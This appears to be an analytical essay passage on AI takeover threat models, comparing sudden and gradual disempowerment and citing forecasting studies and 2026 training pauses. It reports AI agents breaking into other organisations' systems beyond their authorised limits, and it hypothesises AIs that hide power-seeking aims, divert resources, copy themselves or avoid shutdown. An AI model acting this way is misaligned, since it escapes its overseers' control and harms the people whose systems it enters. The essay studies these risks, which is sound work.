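### Four arguments against three stories

The four sceptical arguments do very different amounts of damage to the sudden story and the two slow ones.

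| Sceptical argument | Sudden takeover | Gradual, through superior intelligence | Gradual, through replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaos makes the future unpredictable | Moderate damage. A single bid for power can fail through bad luck, though the AI can look for a plan that avoids chaos. | Little damage. The AI can correct its course, and luck evens out over many decisions. | Almost none. The human workers can't predict chaotic systems either. |
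| Some computations have no shortcut | Moderate damage if the AI must design new technology without testing it, and little if it uses existing methods. | Little damage. Approximate answers are enough, if they are better than those of rivals. | Almost none. People already do these jobs without shortcuts. |
| Knowledge must wait for experiments | Severe damage if the AI needs new physical technology within weeks, and little if hacking or blackmail would be enough. | Moderate damage. Waiting slows the AI's gains, but it has no deadline. | Little damage. Slow testing may delay robots, but most office jobs need no new science. |
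| The smartest people seldom rule | Moderate damage. Cleverness rarely defeats an army, though no human genius could make copies of himself. | Severe damage. This story needs intelligence to win out over money, allies and rank. | Almost none, and it may even support the story. |

The last cell needs explanation. If power comes mainly from the positions people hold, as the comparison of Roosevelt with Fermi suggests, an AI can gain power by being given such a position. A bank that lets an AI approve loans gives the AI power over thousands of borrowers, whether the AI is brilliant or mediocre.

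The verdicts for the second slow story all depend on the assumption that AI can match people at most jobs. If AI stayed well below human level at managing staff, for instance, the replacement story would be much weaker, and so would the other two.

### Wouldn't people own the machines?

Ownership may be the best reason to doubt the replacement story, though none of the four arguments is about who owns the AIs. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a set of rough notes on Kulveit and colleagues' paper, accepts that people will stop earning wages. It argues that if AIs don't earn wages either, all income will go to the owners of capital, such as factories, data centres and shares in companies, and that those owners will be human. They can use AIs to invest the money as skilfully as any AI could invest its own.

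The author suggests that if AIs did earn wages, competition between them might push their pay down to the cost of running the AIs, because companies can quickly make more computers. The AIs would then have nothing to save. If they earned more than that, governments could tax the income at over 50 per cent and give the money to people.

The author therefore expects most people to lose power to a few other people. Everyone would lose it only if the AIs were *misaligned*, meaning they pursued aims their owners didn't share. If the AIs were aligned, the few dozen people in charge of the leading countries and AI companies could ask honest AI advisers where events were heading, and agree to stop before they lost control themselves. The author guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned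 AI.

This objection doesn't assume that the returns to intelligence are limited. The owners' AIs could be superintelligent, and the more useful they were, the richer the owners would become.

It is also much less reassuring for most people than for the owners. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that replacing human labour with AI would make those who already have power more effective and harder to remove. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.) Few people own enough to live on. In a discussion of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, one commenter says that 7 per cent of American tax returns include income from rent, and that most of those taxpayers couldn't live on the rent alone.

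Jan Kulveit replied to the notes himself. He thinks it would be hard to keep a fair share of a radically changing economy, because someone who owns part of today's companies may own little of the ones that replace them. Property rights also depend on a state that enforces them. The notes' author asked why this would matter more than it does now. Another participant answered that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. If everyone lived on investments or government payments, everyone would be in the pensioner's position.

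Another reply was that the law already bars most people from the best investments. In 2025, most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to buy shares in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. But the law would presumably exclude most AIs too, so these restrictions seem to favour rich people over poor people rather than AIs over humans.

The claim that AIs could never save was also disputed. The same reasoning would seem to show that companies can't grow, since competition should push their income down to their costs. But some companies earn more than they spend, invest the difference and build a lasting lead. AI-run companies might do the same, and they might also avoid tax by disguising spending on their own aims as business expenses.

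Kulveit replies that people can own something in name without controlling it. Britain's tax authority, for example, is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Its predecessors collected customs duties from about the 13th century, when the king had a large say in what they collected and could spend the money. The present king has no such say and can't spend the money. AIs might similarly run the economy in the name of human owners who have no real say in it.

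A commenter objected that British kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed after fighting Parliament, James II was deposed, and later kings gave way partly because they remembered what had happened to earlier ones. On this reading, the history looks more like a violent AI takeover in a few countries, followed by surrender in the rest. The comparison still shows that legal titles can outlast real power by centuries, but not that owners would give up that power peacefully.

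Kulveit also asks whom a government's AIs would be loyal to. If they served the state as an institution, officials might end up approving decisions they had no part in making. If they served the president personally, the country would have become a dictatorship. Neither outcome requires an AI to disobey anyone. The notes' author replied that the officials would see the first outcome coming and could change the AIs' goals. That may be true of a president with clear legal authority over the AIs, but it is harder to see how a thousand officials with different interests would agree on new goals.

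Owners might even give up control knowingly. One participant in the discussion imagines people accepting a deal that makes them rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which their AI takes over and does as it likes. Each person who accepted would put pressure on rivals to do the same, since anyone who refused might fall behind and have nothing left to protect.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* works through the strongest case for the replacement story and finds it more convincing than its author expected, though still less likely than other dangers. In the version the paper takes most seriously, AIs don't seek power but are somewhat misaligned. Competition forces owners to use them anyway, and each AI gives its owner a little value while diverting more than 99 per cent of what it produces to its own aims.

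Economists can't yet settle the dispute. *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* argues that most economic models of a world with AGI are irrelevant or misleading, because they change a few numbers and assume that society keeps its present structure. That criticism applies to the models in which wages fall to nothing, the models in which owners stay rich, and the growth table above.

Limited returns to intelligence might make ownership somewhat safer, since an owner could more easily understand AIs that were no smarter than she was. But she would still struggle to keep up with a large number of them. If 10,000 AIs of human ability each wrote her one report a week, she would have about 14 seconds for each if she spent 40 hours reading. She could ask another AI to summarise the reports, but that AI would then choose what she learned about her company.

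## If AI gains power slowly, will people have time to correct course?

In the growth example, AIs still came to control half of everything, but low returns to intelligence delayed this by about two centuries. The value of such a delay depends on how people use it. They might learn to build AIs that reliably do what people want, or decide which jobs to keep for themselves. If they just keep handing work over to AIs, a later generation will still lose control.

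### Learning from failures

Yudkowsky and Soares's book describes a superintelligence that its makers can't correct. Clara Collier wrote a critical review of the book, and in the discussion of *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to that review, she argues that the story makes sense only if the first AI with general intelligence is radically different from the systems before it.

Another commenter is optimistic because, without a sudden jump, developers can release a flawed AI, see what goes wrong and fix it in the next version. The commenter's example is Bing's Sydney personality, which developers avoided in later models. But a few lines of instructions can still bring Sydney back, so the developers seem to have hidden the fault without removing it.

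Repeated correction can still remove most of an AI's faults. Suppose an AI has 1,000 faults, and each yearly release reveals half of those that remain, which the developers then fix. After three years 125 faults are left, and after ten years about one. But if 50 of the 1,000 appear only once the AI is too powerful to correct, the yearly fixes reduce only the other 950. About 51 faults are then left after ten years, and more time would hardly lower that number.

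The optimistic commenter expects AIs to end up in control, and is optimistic about what kind of AIs they would be. The commenter compares them to genetically engineered people who are smarter and healthier than everyone else. Such people would rise to the top of companies and governments through ordinary careers, without taking over on any particular day.

### The first failure nobody can undo

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that AI gaining power gradually doesn't remove the main difficulty. At some point, AIs will become strong enough to take control, and if their goals are wrong then, people won't get a second attempt. The online discussion *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes Christiano, who agrees that people have to succeed at the first critical attempt but thinks they can learn something from earlier failures.

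How much people can learn depends on how many things change at the critical point. Suppose 20 things do, one of which might be that AIs write most of their successors' code. If people have a 95 per cent chance of being properly prepared for each change, independently of the others, they have only a 36 per cent chance of being prepared for all 20. With five changes, the chance is 77 per cent. A slow rise helps because people face many of the changes early, while they can still survive a mistake.

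People can't rehearse every problem on weaker AI systems. If an AI secretly wants influence, as in Christiano's story, people would learn little from years of good behaviour about what it would do once it could take over. Practice on weaker systems should be a fairly good guide to stronger ones if AIs rarely hide their aims. Slow progress therefore helps much more if people can also detect deception.

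### Does the threshold for a takeover move?

In 2022, the AI safety researchers Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein answered Grace's essay, which had asked whether AIs somewhat more capable than the best human could take control. They argue that people won't stop at that level. Some of the things people want, such as preventing all diseases, are extremely hard, and competition keeps making other goals harder. If one party uses AI to place its election advertisements, for example, its opponents need an AI that can beat that one. Eventually, they argue, people will want AIs that can do things harder than taking power from humanity, and those AIs could take power too.

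They deliberately left open when this would happen, so someone who rejects a sudden takeover can still accept their argument. A sceptic could reject it by arguing that intelligence reaches a ceiling before a takeover becomes possible, or that people will decide to stop building more capable AIs.

A commenter gave a different reply, arguing that the threshold for taking over the world changes over time. An AI that could take over the world of 2022 might fail against a later world with better defences and its own AIs. The commenter notes that the Spanish conquest of the Inca Empire started with 168 soldiers, and that a much smaller modern force could probably defeat the same empire. That trend doesn't continue until a single soldier can conquer the world, partly because the other side gets modern weapons too. Anyone planning a coup also has to persuade other soldiers to join and trust them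 not to back out. AIs might find this easier, especially if they were copies of each other.

A simple model shows when a moving threshold would be enough. Suppose a takeover requires $m$ times the ability that AIs have today. AI ability doubles every $a$ years, and the ability that a takeover requires doubles every $b$ years. As long as $a$ is smaller than $b$, AIs reach the threshold after

$$T = \frac{\log_2 m}{1/a - 1/b}$$

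years. If $a$ is equal to $b$ or larger, they never reach it. The table assumes that $m$ is 8.

| AI ability doubles every | Ability needed for a takeover doubles every | AIs can take over after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Stays the same | 3 years |
| 1 year | 2 years | 6 years |
| 2 years | 2 years | Never |
| 2 years | 4 years | 12 years |

A comparison of the second and third rows shows that slowing AI down by half prevents the takeover. In the last row, the same slowdown only postpones it, because the defences slow down too. Defences could easily slow down with AI if the defenders rely on it. For example, slow experiments would delay both an attacker's new virus and the vaccine against it. Lower returns to intelligence protect people best where defences improve without AI's help, as when courts settle who is liable for an AI's mistakes.

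One of the two researchers conceded that their answer to Grace hadn't dealt with this point well. But he expected AI to improve much faster than people's ability to cope with it. He also worried about a world in which people own the whole economy on paper but find it harder and harder to get what they want from it. Better defences against conquest wouldn't help in that world, because nobody would be attacking.

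The commenter wasn't sure that such a world would be worse than ours. Large corporations already outsmart their customers sometimes, yet most people live far better than anyone did in the Stone Age. The researcher replied that the benefits might rise at first and then fall. For instance, an AI that is slightly better at advertising products may help people find things they like, but one that can sell anybody anything may ruin them.

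### How slow is slow?

A takeoff that counts as slow by Christiano's definition might last only about four years. A country that votes every four years might hold just one general election in that time. Even the commenter who expected the threshold to move feared that society would adapt too slowly, despite years of clear warning.

People have corrected course on a dangerous technology before. In 1974, two chemists warned that CFCs, gases then common in fridges and spray cans, could damage the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to restrict CFCs in 1987, and the layer has since begun to recover. It helped that scientists had found a hole in the layer by 1985 and that manufacturers could develop replacements.

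The longer people wait to replace an AI with human workers, the fewer humans may be able to do the job. If a hospital lets an AI read all its scans and the managers regret this after a year, they can rehire the radiologists they dismissed. After twenty years, most of those radiologists will have retired and nobody will have trained to replace them. Training new ones takes over a decade, counting medical school, and until they qualify the hospital has to keep using an AI its managers no longer trust.

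So an extra year helps less if it comes late. Early on, the hospital could easily reverse its decision but has little evidence that it should. By the time it has that evidence, reversing the decision is much harder. Keeping some radiologists in practice would let the hospital go back, though one competing on price would be tempted to save their salaries.

### What sceptics and worried experts disagree about

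Few sceptics have given numbers for how slowly they expect AI to gain power. Some did in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a 2024 Forecasting Research Institute study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, which brought together eleven sceptics and eleven people worried about AI. The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, had all put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1 per cent. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew a lot about AI.

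For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the sceptics and the worried participants read background material, made forecasts, argued online and held video calls in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. The main question was whether AI would cause an *existential catastrophe* by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse that left fewer than a million people, or a tiny world economy, for at least a million years.

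The table gives each group's median answers. A "severe outcome" means that AI causes extinction, the loss of half the population, or average well-being below 4 out of 10.

| Question | Sceptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, first forecast | 0.10 per cent | 25 per cent |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, final forecast | 0.12 per cent | 20 per cent |
| AI that outperforms people in over 95 per cent of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100 | 90 per cent | 88 per cent |
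| Severe outcome before 2100 | 7.6 per cent | 35 per cent |
| Severe outcome between 2100 and 2200 | 12 per cent | 3 per cent |
| Severe outcome between 2200 and 3023 | 20 per cent | 1 per cent |
| Severe outcome at any time in the next thousand years | 30 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force deciding the future | 2450 | 2045 |

(Medians for separate periods needn't add up to the median for the whole.)

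The discussions changed few minds, although the participants could summarise each other's arguments well. Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts. Three of them said they did so because governments and the public had responded to the risk, which suggests they thought people could correct course.

The sceptics and the worried participants both expected AI to surpass people at most kinds of thinking this century. They disagreed about how long AI would then take to far exceed people at everything that matters, how often AIs would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics expected many important tasks to keep needing humans, and thought AI would be slow to gain physical abilities. They also gave a 20 per cent chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely,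 compared with 4 per cent among the worried. One worried participant listed the limits of intelligence among the sceptics' best arguments, because an AI might also need data, energy and robot bodies.

Rosenberg and colleagues trace some of the disagreement to assumptions that have little to do with AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted predictions that depend on many steps of reasoning. The worried participants started from the fact that many large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived.

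Over a thousand years, the sceptics' estimate of the risk is three quarters as high as the worried group's, so the two groups disagree mostly about when the harm would happen. The sceptics' forecasts imply a risk of roughly 0.1 per cent a year in both this century and the next. If they thought people would use the extra time to make AI safe, we might expect their forecast of the yearly risk to fall after 2100. It doesn't fall until after 2200, perhaps because they expect the most dangerous AIs to arrive late.

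A sceptic of this kind who dismisses a takeover by 2100 may still doubt that humans will stay in charge. Only three of the eleven said AI would never replace humans as the main force deciding the future, though some participants didn't think being replaced would necessarily be bad. The 30 per cent also includes harm from people misusing AI, so it isn't an estimate of the risk of gradually losing control to AI.

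The groups were small, and the organisers chose them because they disagreed. Nobody has shown that they can forecast technology a century ahead. The figures are therefore poor evidence about the year 2800, but they show which parts of the worried group's view these sceptics reject.

Waiting may not settle the argument in time, either. The participants and organisers proposed about 250 events that could change people's minds by 2030. One of the best was evaluators finding that AIs could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic gave this a 1 per cent chance and the median worried participant 25 per cent. Even so, learning whether it had happened would close only about 5 per cent of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant.

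### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing or training got into other organisations' computer systems without authorisation. OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Anthropic stopped some outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

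Within a month of restarting its largest run, OpenAI paused training again after another breach. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026) that the company would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

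These decisions are evidence that companies will act on at least some warnings before it is too late. Both companies interrupted valuable work before their AIs had caused a catastrophe, and OpenAI gave up a release while rivals were launching new models. The second pause is harder to interpret. It might show that OpenAI was still watching closely, that its first round of fixes hadn't worked, or quite possibly both.

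The pauses were also short, and each company decided on its own. A company that pauses for a year while its rivals continue could lose its place among the leaders. Anthropic had already dropped a pledge to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

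Rosenberg and colleagues had asked about a much bigger step, an enforced international pause in AI development of at least six months. The median worried participant put the risk of existential catastrophe at 9 per cent if such a pause happened by 2030 and about 22 per cent if none did. The sceptics' estimate hardly changed. A world in which governments could agree on a pause would probably be safer in other ways too, so the difference can't all be credited to the pause itself.

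The events of 2026 also came close to something the sceptics had thought unlikely. Sceptics gave a 5 per cent chance, and worried participants 30 per cent, that by 2030 developers would try to disable or destroy one of their own expensive AIs after it sought power, for example by hacking without instructions. Stopping a training run may not count as disabling an AI, but even a clear case would have raised the median sceptic's estimate of the risk of catastrophe only to 0.20 per cent.

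A slower loss of influence would give people much less to react to. The breaches of 2026 had identifiable victims, broke obvious rules and came from systems that two companies could switch off. A gradual loss could instead happen through a thousand local councils that each let an AI decide which families get housing first. Every council could follow the law and most applicants could get an answer sooner, while officials gradually stopped reading the files. No single event would give anyone a reason to pause, and no company could reverse the decisions of all thousand councils. Pausing the training of the next AI would also leave the current one making these decisions.

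To find out whether people can correct this kind of change, researchers would have to study organisations that have already handed work to AI. They could record how many later took the work back, how long that took and how much it cost. The hospital in the earlier example could switch off its AI for one week a year and check whether its staff could still read the scans.
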